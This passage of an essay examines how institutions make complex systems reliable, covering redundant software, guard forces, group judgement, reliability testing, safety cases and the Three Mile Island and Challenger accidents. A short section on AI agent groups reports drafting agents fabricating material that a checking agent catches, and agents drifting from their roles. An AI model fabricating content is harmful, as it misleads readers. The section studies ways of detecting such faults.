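Six of the 27 programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

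Voting among these programs would still have helped. Based on the published counts, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail on the same test, and so could defeat a majority vote, about 37 times in a million. The average program on its own failed 702 times in a million. The vote would therefore have been about 19 times better than the average program, though it would have been more than 600 times better if the failures had been independent. The typical trio would have done worse than any of the six programs that never failed, but nobody could have identified those six in advance.

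The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the points can line up in more than one order. Different backgrounds gave little protection, since the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

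Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so everyone makes mistakes there, and the programmers did largely agree on which parts had given them trouble. Or compilers and ordinary testing may catch one person's slips but miss the misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, we should expect the faults that remain in a well-inspected product to be shared ones.

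The experiment covered only one problem, and its programs had at most about a thousand lines, while many real control systems have millions. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than calculations based on independence imply, not that they are useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the study sharply, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to reduce the faults behind these joint failures.

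Redundancy protects better against physical wear than against design faults. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts the two. Two pumps usually wear out at different times, so a spare helps a great deal. But if both pumps have the same design error, they may fail under the same conditions.

A second version of a program can also serve as an alarm. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely by other means. Swedish railway signals similarly turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Both arrangements work without identifying which program is right, but they need a safe state to fall back on, and they give no warning when both programs make the same mistake.

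People's failures can also share a common cause if the same person appointed them all. Sah and Stiglitz compare an organisation in which two managers each choose their own successor with one in which the senior manager chooses both. Suppose a competent manager picks a competent successor 90% of the time and an incompetent one does so 50% of the time. Either way, five in six managers are competent in the long run. But both are incompetent 5% of the time if the senior manager chooses both successors, compared with 2.8% if each manager chooses their own. An institution that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first missed is most at risk when both are incompetent.

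### Extra guards

Reviewers can also behave differently because there are other reviewers. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the American government to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure in three ways. A larger force is more likely to include someone who works for the attackers, and one such insider may defeat the whole force. Guards may shirk because they expect colleagues to deal with trouble. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

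*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) examines Sagan's model of shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, a force of two is 84% effective, a force of four 76%, and a force of six 0%.

Bunn accepts that treating guards like spare pumps is a mistake, but he shows that the result depends heavily on how each extra guard is assumed to affect the others. If each one instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, six guards are 91% effective. If the reduction is 5%, they are more than 99% effective. No public data show which assumption is closest to the truth. Many facilities have large guard forces, and Bunn takes this as a sign that experienced people do not expect effectiveness to collapse at six guards, though habit could also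 explain those forces.

He also gives reasons why extra guards might make each guard better. Guards at some American power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It would also have enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. And one traitor among twenty guards matters less than one among five. But if plants hire in a hurry, they may skimp on background checks and training.

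*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation study, found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is at a real power plant. Bunn's suggestion is more promising. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, and the results could show how performance changes with the size of the guard force. But guards usually know when a mock attack is under way, so they are unlikely to shirk as they might on an ordinary night.

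The benefit of a second signature can disappear if reviewers become less careful. In the earlier example, one reviewer accepts 30% of bad proposals. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each accepts 55%, together they accept 0.55², or about 30%, the same share as one reviewer working alone.

### Experiments on human groups

So far the evidence about people has come from models, with assumed numbers. Psychologists have also measured how groups perform.

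In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) put several hundred people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on the parts of an intelligence test. A group's general ability was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence or that of its cleverest member. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

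Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this line of research and found little support for a single general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran new studies and found that members' individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) then pooled more than twenty studies, with over a thousand groups, in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* and again found a general factor. The way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This is the stronger evidence because the sample is larger, but Woolley co-wrote the paper, and an independent replication would be more persuasive.

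Even if the factor is real, it mainly helps explain why some groups do better than others. It doesn't show that a group will do better than its best member. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) made that comparison directly in *Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy*. More than a thousand people tried to assign students to rooms in the way that best satisfied the students within various constraints. The experimenters made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and constraints. They first tested everyone alone, then randomly assigned people to work in groups or independently.

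On simple versions of the task, groups spent more time coordinating than their gains justified. On complex versions, groups were as fast as the fastest of a comparable set of individuals and more efficient than the most efficient one. They tried more solutions and searched more widely. But the best individuals' solutions were still at least as good as the groups', so a group's main advantage was getting a good answer quickly.

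Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of existing teams, which may differ in many ways. The result probably applies best to work such as planning a test programme, where people can see whether one solution beats another. A design review often lacks that feedback, because a hidden flaw does not lower any visible score. None of these experiments measures failures that occur once in ten thousand decisions, because an hour in a laboratory is too short to observe them.

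Discussion can also remove the independence that makes a group accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked students in Zurich to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics over several rounds. Between rounds, some students saw either the average or all of the other students' estimates, while others saw none. The estimates of those who saw other answers moved closer together without becoming much more accurate as a group, and these students became more confident. A manager who judged the group only by its agreement and confidence would have trusted it more as its estimates became less independent.

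This convergence limits how much a group gains from adding members. If n people's errors have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) people with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people's average is about as accurate as that of five independent people, and so is a thousand people's. An organisation in that position would gain much more from one reviewer with different sources of information than from another hundred of the usual kind.

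Discussion can still help reviewers, because a single engineer may know the decisive fact and the others can't use it until they hear it. Asking everyone for a written judgement before the meeting keeps some independence while letting people share what they know.

### Morton Thiokol's share price

A stock market combines investors' judgements without a meeting. On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) studied how investors reacted that day to four major contractors on the Shuttle programme: Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Rockwell and Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters.

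Investors sold all four shares soon after the news broke. By the close of trading, Morton Thiokol had lost more than a tenth of its value, while the others had lost only a few per cent. Months later, a presidential commission traced the accident to a failed seal in one of Thiokol's boosters. Maloney and Mulherin looked for insider trading and could not establish how investors had identified the right company so quickly.

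Writers on the wisdom of crowds often cite this striking case, but it is a single event. A random guess among the four contractors would have had a one in four chance of being right. Traders may also have reasoned that boosters full of burning fuel were the most likely cause, or that Thiokol had the most to lose whatever the cause. A convincing test would need many accidents, including those in which the stock that fell the most belonged to a company that was not at fault.

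The lesson for safety is also limited because the market identified Thiokol as the responsible company only after the Shuttle had broken apart. Thiokol engineers had argued against the launch the night before, but the share price did not reflect their concerns. After the accident, investors had strong reasons to look for the company responsible. Before it, those who knew about the seals had no easy way to profit from the knowledge, and few outsiders had any reason to ask.

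### Groups of AI agents

Some researchers now try to get reliable work from groups of AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks with some independence. Agents cost far less than people, which weakens the main obstacle in Sah and Stiglitz's argument. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program because AI-written code is cheap. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason for caution, since versions written by a single model probably share more faults than those written by 27 students. Even versions from different models may share some faults if the models learned from similar text.

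A group can give its members different roles instead of making them copies of one another. Waites (2026), in *Artificial organisations*, describes a system in which three agents write a document. One drafts the text, a second checks the draft's claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources, so it can't use them to fill gaps in the text. The first agent then revises the draft.

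Over 474 tasks, the checking agent detected fabricated material in 52% of drafts. Waites also reports that quality improved by 79% over an average of 4.3 rounds. When a task could not be done without making something up, the system tended to move from trying to fabricate towards honestly refusing and offering alternatives, although nobody had instructed it to.

An advantage of the design is that software enforces the separation by denying agents access to certain files, so it does not depend on their obeying instructions. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites compares this with human peer review, where anonymity depends on reviewers obeying an instruction not to work out who wrote a paper.

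The results are weaker evidence that the division of roles caused the improvement, because a single agent that redrafted its work four times might have improved as well. The detection figure also leaves out how many fabrications the checker missed and how many sound claims it flagged. Waites presents the figures as observations consistent with the idea and calls for controlled experiments.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) calls an organisational principle constructive if a system that uses it performs better on average, over a set of tasks, than the same system under a baseline principle. An experiment on Waites's system would have to measure this difference, and the natural baseline would be one agent with the same model, sources and computing budget.

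They also warn that specialised agents can miscoordinate or drift out of their assigned roles in long exchanges, and that a defective agent can damage the work of the rest. Systems of agents are also easier to manipulate than a single model, according to work they cite. In their example of medical diagnosis, a designer can divide the work by specialism, like a hospital's departments, or by step, like a production line. The first makes it easier to choose the right expert for a case, and the second makes it easier to find where an error entered. Human organisations have long faced the same choice, but the answers may differ for agents, because people don't usually forget their roles partway through a task.

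### Conditions for doing better

Some of the conditions for a group to outperform its members follow from arithmetic, while others rest on a few experiments.

- **Competence:** Members must be more likely to approve good proposals than bad ones, and the approval rule must suit the mistakes they tend to make. This follows from the mathematics.
- **Separate causes of error:** Members need different information, methods or training, and counting how often they fail together is the best check. Knight and Leveson provide strong evidence, though for one programming problem.
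- **Judgement before discussion:** Members should record their own views before they hear anyone else's. The Zurich experiment supports this for numerical estimates, but design reviews may differ.
- **Undiminished effort:** Each member must work about as hard as they would alone. Sagan's argument is plausible, but nobody has published good measurements of the effect at nuclear sites.
- **A suitable task:** The work must be complex enough, or divide well enough, to repay the cost of coordination. The room-assignment experiment is good evidence for problems with a visible score.
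- **A rule that fits the stakes:** If a wrong approval could kill people, the group should require more approvals and accept that it will reject more sound proposals.
- **A dependable way of combining judgements:** The chair, voting circuit or software that turns opinions into a decision must be more reliable than the members, or it may undo what the group has gained.

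## How can an institution know that a system is reliable before it has failed?

However well an organisation arranges its reviewers, they can only judge a machine on the evidence they have. For many products, testing supplies enough evidence. A light bulb maker, for example, can run a thousand bulbs until they burn out. But nobody can fly a fleet of airliners until they crash, and a machine that has never failed may be extremely reliable or may not have been used long enough to fail.

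### What a clean test record proves

If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given the machine less than a 5% chance of getting through the test. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as three per thousand hours. To support the claim that it meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, it would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would shorten this to 342 years.

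The target is less extreme than it sounds, partly because each aircraft has many systems that must meet it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even one system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

They also calculated how likely a machine is to keep working after a test with no failures, if nothing else is known about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). A machine that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, and a 9% chance of surviving the next ten thousand. Claiming that it will keep working for much longer than the test lasted requires other evidence.

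One hope was that the trend in failures during debugging would show when a program is reliable enough. Programmers fix a fault each time the program fails, so failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this at NASA with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. A life-critical system would need a failure rate of about three per million billion inputs. If the trend had continued, the program would have reached that rate after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

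Debugging slows down over time because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the repair are weaker evidence that the repaired system is reliable.

Testing works much better for modest targets. To show that a reactor's shutdown system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 emergencies, engineers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software was better than this. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that cheap computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts were now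 whether the simulator resembled the real plant and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Requirements had also become stricter, with the protection system of a planned British reactor supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B some twenty years earlier.

### What engineers add to testing

Engineers who understand why a machine works can rule out many failures before they happen. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the method that makers of aircraft controls use.

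Engineers first describe the environment, which for an autopilot includes the weather, the aircraft's aerodynamics and how often each sensor fails. They then specify what the system must do there, such as hold the aircraft's altitude within a certain range. Doing both well rules out the mistake behind the loss of Ariane 5, whose software specification left out the rocket's new trajectory.

Next, engineers look for hazards. They go through the system's outputs and ask what would happen if each one were late, wrong or missing. Their remedies can bring new hazards, so if they add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, they must then consider how that system might fail. They repeat the process until no new hazards appear. This analysis can catch dangerous behaviour that the specification allows, such as the Mars Polar Lander cutting its engines too early.

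The engineers also build a model that predicts the whole system's performance from its parts. For example, if either of two pumps can do the job alone, and each fails independently on one mission in 10,000, both will fail on one mission in 100 million. Showing that a single pump meets its standard takes about 30,000 missions without a failure, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million. The model therefore lets engineers support the figure for the pair with far fewer tests, and rule out ordinary wear as a likely cause of disaster, but only if the failures are independent.

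Butler and Finelli show how much a system's estimated reliability depends on the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In their example, three versions vote on each output, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, the system fails about once every 93 million hours. If the versions always fail together, it fails about once every 280 hours.

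Tests can check a model's predictions as well as whether a part survives. A model might predict that a bracket will bend by two millimetres under its working load. If the bracket bends by three without breaking, it passes the test, but the model is wrong, and its predictions for loads that engineers cannot test may be wrong too. If measurements match predictions across many loads, engineers can rule out most large errors in the model, which they could not do if they knew only that the part had survived.

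Engineers then add a margin, perhaps by making the bracket strong enough for twice the expected load. This covers small errors in the earlier steps, even unnoticed ones, as long as they act like extra load. Software rarely has an equivalent because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, margins rely on behaviour that changes smoothly with stress. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles the number 10 correctly may still fail on 9.

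Finally, people other than the developers verify that the finished system meets its specification. They catch many slips that the developers overlook in their own work. For more dangerous systems, the rules require more separation between developers and verifiers. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at this stage. They trace the failures, including the 737 MAX crashes, to the earlier work of finding hazards and making sure the requirements deal with them. Neither verification nor a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification can catch a mistake in the specification.

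In their earlier report on assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this analysis can make a practical amount of testing enough. If it leaves engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure are enough to expect another 10n. A small first fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in a year therefore needs only 10,000 hours of testing, and each year of service without failure supports a larger fleet in the next. The first users take more risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the risk is acceptable throughout.

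This result depends mostly on the initial 95% confidence that the system will not fail, which limits the risk to 5% before any testing. After n hours without failure, the chance of failure in the next 10n hours is about 3.6% in the worst case. Someone who started from ignorance would put that chance at 91% after the same n hours.

So much initial confidence is hard to justify. If an organisation's method has produced n ultra-reliable systems in n attempts, and nobody knows anything else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row. Few organisations have built 18 ultra-reliable systems in the same way, and any that had would also need to know that all 18 were ultra-reliable.

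### The safety case

Someone has to assemble all this evidence into a form that a manager or regulator can judge, such as a *safety case*, which is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might begin with the claim that a reactor's cooling system will fail in no more than one emergency in 10,000. The author divides this into smaller claims about the pumps, the power supply and the controls, until each can be supported by a test, a calculation or an inspection.

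The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. An explicit argument is also easier to criticize. A reader might notice, for instance, the lack of evidence that a system's two pumps have separate power supplies.

A safety case is vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and notice evidence that fits what one already believes. Its author must show that the system is safe, and can usually find plenty of supporting evidence because even dangerous machines work on most days. A neat structure may make the bias harder to spot, since every claim in the document has evidence beside it and any hazard that nobody thought of is missing.

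An analyst may also write a safety case to fit a decision that others have already made. Once a company has paid for a machine and announced a delivery date, everyone knows the safety case has to conclude that the machine is safe. If the estimated risk of failure is ten times too high, the analyst can bring it down by assuming slightly better pumps and slightly less connection between their failures. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist Downer (2017) argues that regulators should have refused to approve the supersonic airliner Concorde because its design had so little precedent. He thinks they probably would have refused if the British and French governments had not invested so much politically in its success.

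Standards can have a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the aviation software guidelines as requiring a very low probability of failure, admitting that nobody can prove it, and accepting another, insufficient method instead. They later acknowledged that some readers had called this a caricature. In 2011 they complained that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still disagreed about what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability. No one was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, either.

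The argument may also be wrong. Suppose engineers present a safety case for one failure per billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake and the system fails once per 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then about one failure per ten million hours, a hundred times worse than the claim. Checking the argument more carefully could lower that rate much more than using better parts, which would hardly change it.

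Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to look for reasons to doubt safety cases. This seems the right remedy for confirmation bias, though it probably works best when the critics do not report to whoever promised the delivery date.

### Downer's explanation of airline safety

Downer doubts that tests and analysis can ever establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A test is informative only if it resembles real service in every way that matters, and nobody can list all of those ways. Regulators test whether a jet engine can withstand a bird strike by firing dead birds into it from a cannon. The birds must be freshly killed because thawed ones have lost moisture, and experts still argue about the species, number and speed. Such doubts are tolerable if the target is one failure in a thousand, but they could easily undermine a claim of one in a billion.

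In a later essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he describes a "march of nines", in which going from 99.99% to 99.999% reliability requires engineers to anticipate events ten times as rare. New airliners generally meet their reliability targets, although by this reasoning nobody should be able to predict that they will.

Downer's explanation is that new airliners differ little from earlier ones, because manufacturers have been refining the same basic design for almost seventy years. Regulators in effect start from the service record of earlier aircraft and judge whether the changes will make it worse. Manufacturers waited to adopt electronic flight controls and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised large fuel savings.

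A stable design also lets manufacturers learn from accidents. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in the 1950s, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since, and the lesson still applies because new airliners are still pressurised metal or composite tubes. Downer's *Rational Accidents* is named after accidents that happen because engineers hold reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false.

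Downer's counter-example is Concorde, which made about 50,000 flights and crashed once, in July 2000. He considers that record at least ten times worse than that of conventional airliners. Before the crash Concorde's record had looked excellent, but even 50,000 flights without a crash would have ruled out only rates above 60 crashes per million flights. A single crash is also weak evidence for Downer's view, but it does favour him, because an aircraft that crashed once per million flights would have had only about a 5% chance of crashing in 50,000 flights.

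Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for their service record to confirm predictions of their reliability. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators really do depend on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only claim to. The safety assessments for Fukushima relied on false assumptions about tsunamis and the independence of the backup generators.

### How far can analysis go without experience?

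Bloomfield and Rushby observe that verification has not failed in modern aircraft, which is good evidence for analysis. Downer could reply that manufacturers have been verifying familiar designs. In both accounts, the remaining faults are mistakes about the world outside the machine, such as a missed hazard or a false belief about tsunamis.

Downer's account also depends on analysis, because someone has to decide whether a change is small. The guidance software on Ariane 5 had barely changed, but the rocket had. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether experience of building an automatic landing system should count as evidence that a new set of electronic flight controls is reliable, and say that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another that is too weak to bear it.

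First-time successes in spaceflight seem to show that analysis can establish reliability before a system is used. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt in 1969, and the Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight into orbit in 1981. Neither had a service record, although an earlier Apollo crew had rehearsed much of the landing in lunar orbit. Analysis, together with tests of the parts, can make a very new machine work the first time.

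But one success is weak evidence of how often the machine will fail later. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, and a machine that fails at that rate has a 98.5% chance of succeeding on its first flight. Some first flights fail, as Ariane 5's did, so a fair estimate would have to count both the successes and the failures.

On this evidence, analysis can probably reduce a new design's failure rate to about one in a hundred uses, and perhaps much lower if the design is simple. Airliners reached a failure rate per hour millions of times lower than that only after decades of service with similar designs.

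### When the design changes every year

If Downer is right, the maker of a fundamentally different design has to gather evidence of its reliability almost from scratch. How much the maker can learn in a year then depends on how many it sells. A thousand machines running continuously for a year accumulate 8.8 million hours, which, if none fails, is enough to rule out rates above about one failure per three million hours. If a fundamentally different design replaces them every January, the maker can never rule out rates lower than that.

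A million copies would reach three billion hours in about four months. A mass-market producer could therefore learn a great deal about each design, but its customers would discover the failures. That might be acceptable for a phone, where a failure affects one person, but not for a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe. The hours without failure would also be evidence of reliability only for the ways people had used the machines.

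If reliability can be established mainly by analysis, a producer can change its designs radically every year, as long as it repeats the analysis for each one. This would be expensive. Downer reports that assessing a new airliner or reactor takes hundreds of highly qualified people several years, so a producer on a yearly cycle would replace each design before anyone had finished assessing it. The producer would also need to understand how each new design works, which is particularly difficult with AI models.

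A compromise is to let the main system change while keeping a simple protection system around it. A reactor's protection system can monitor a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shut the reactor down when they leave a safe range. Because it is simple, engineers can analyse it thoroughly, and much of its service record can still apply when the main system changes. Neither system has to be ultra-reliable for the combination to be. If each new main system fails once in 1,000 uses, and the protection system misses one in 10,000 of those failures, harm follows once in ten million uses.

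The calculation assumes that the guard can recognise new kinds of failure as well as old ones. The guard also needs a safe state to fall back on, which a reactor has but an aircraft in mid-flight may not. Where this protection is impossible, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could either decline to use the system or openly accept a less demanding target for its early years. They regard the second choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence supports.

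## Why do careful organisations still have disasters?

Evidence that a machine is dangerous prevents an accident only if people with authority see it and act on it. Before the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had found the critical fault and written warnings about it. The nuclear industry and NASA also had trained staff, written procedures and formal reviews. Researchers have offered three main explanations for such disasters: the structure of the technology, a gradual drift in what people accept as normal, and constant pressure to save money and effort. Others reply that some organisations have run equally dangerous systems with hardly any serious accidents, and that the rest could copy them.

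### Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow usually explained organisations by who held power in them. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he recalls that when he wrote a paper on Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he quickly decided that something other than power explained what had happened there.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Heat built up and the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left valves on the pumps' pipes closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. The relief valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

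A light on the control panel went out when the controls signalled the valve to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was rising even though the reactor was losing water. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the emergency flow. About half of the reactor's core melted, though the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material. Dulac and colleagues cite this as an accident that happened because operators followed their training. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

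Perrow explained the accident by two features of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. The closed valves, the misleading light and the rising water level each had a simple explanation, but the operators met them all at once. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time or slack for correction. *Normal Accidents* gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled but fairly simple system. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

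Perrow thought that nobody could properly manage a system with both features, because the two call for opposite kinds of control. If the parts interact in ways that headquarters can't foresee, the people closest to the trouble need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But if one person's action affects everyone else within seconds, somebody at the centre has to specify exactly what each person does. At Three Mile Island the operators followed a central rule about the pressuriser that was wrong for their situation. If they had felt free to ignore such rules, they might have avoided this accident but caused others.

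Perrow called the result a *normal accident*. By "normal" he meant that the accident follows from the system's structure, not that it happens often, just as death is normal although each person dies only once. He thought that such a system should perhaps not exist if it could also cause a catastrophe.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, but they object to the way Perrow sorted whole industries by these features. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident (though Scott Sagan has collected enough near misses to suggest that luck helped). He also put manufacturing in the safest category, which is hard to reconcile with the accident record of oil refineries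 and chemical plants. Perrow himself admitted that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly from how many accidents it had, in which case his classification can't explain those accidents.

His pessimism also assumes that every safety measure adds complexity, but only some do. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But as Dulac and colleagues point out, engineers can also remove a hazard, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong pair. Lifeboats work even if nobody has listed every reason a ship might sink. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the valve's real position would have made the plant easier to understand.

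A more basic objection is that the interaction wasn't entirely unforeseen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people wrongly see disasters such as Three Mile Island as freak accidents, when the hazards were well known and organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and survived. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged his colleagues to send out clearer instructions, but none had reached the operators at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. Perrow's theory explains why those operators were confused, but not why nobody had sent them the instructions.

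### Challenger, from the first tests to the eve of launch

The Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup to the first. On Challenger, the seal failed in one of the right-hand booster's joints, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

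The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had based the design of the Shuttle's booster joints on the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. But the Shuttle's O-rings had to take the main force of the gas, which the Titan's O-ring was not designed to do. In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with pressurised water and found that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when it should have tightened. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did. One of them, Leon Ray, reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed in January 1978, warning of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A second memo followed a year later. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and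 Thiokol apparently never received copies.

In 1980 NASA listed the Space Shuttle's booster joint as having a working backup seal, but admitted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second sealing ring would work if the first failed after the motor had reached 40% of its maximum pressure. A year later, on the Shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) into one of the primary rings. The designers had expected no gas to touch the rings. This was the deepest damage ever found to a primary ring in this type of joint on a recovered booster, yet the engineers did not report it to the next top-level readiness review. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the joint had no dependable backup and classified it as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, but kept flying the Shuttle with the same joint.

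*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had seen O-ring erosion on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last one, including nine of the last ten of those. After each discovery, they looked for the cause, estimated how much of a ring could burn away before it stopped sealing, and concluded that some margin remained. The Commission found that as the damage grew, NASA and Thiokol increased how much they considered acceptable. Project managers thought there was ample margin as long as technicians tested each joint for leaks at high pressure before flight. That test probably made the erosion worse by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings.

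In 1985 a booster came back with damage to a secondary ring, which meant the primary ring had failed. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, the two most senior managers in the chain, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

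On 27 January 1986 crosswinds forced NASA to postpone the launch by a day, and forecasters expected temperatures far below freezing overnight. That afternoon in Utah, Thiokol engineer Robert Ebeling called his colleagues together, and they agreed that the cold would take the O-rings well outside anything they had tested. At 5:45 p.m. Florida time they told Marshall. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle projects, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had only raised questions, and later testified that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

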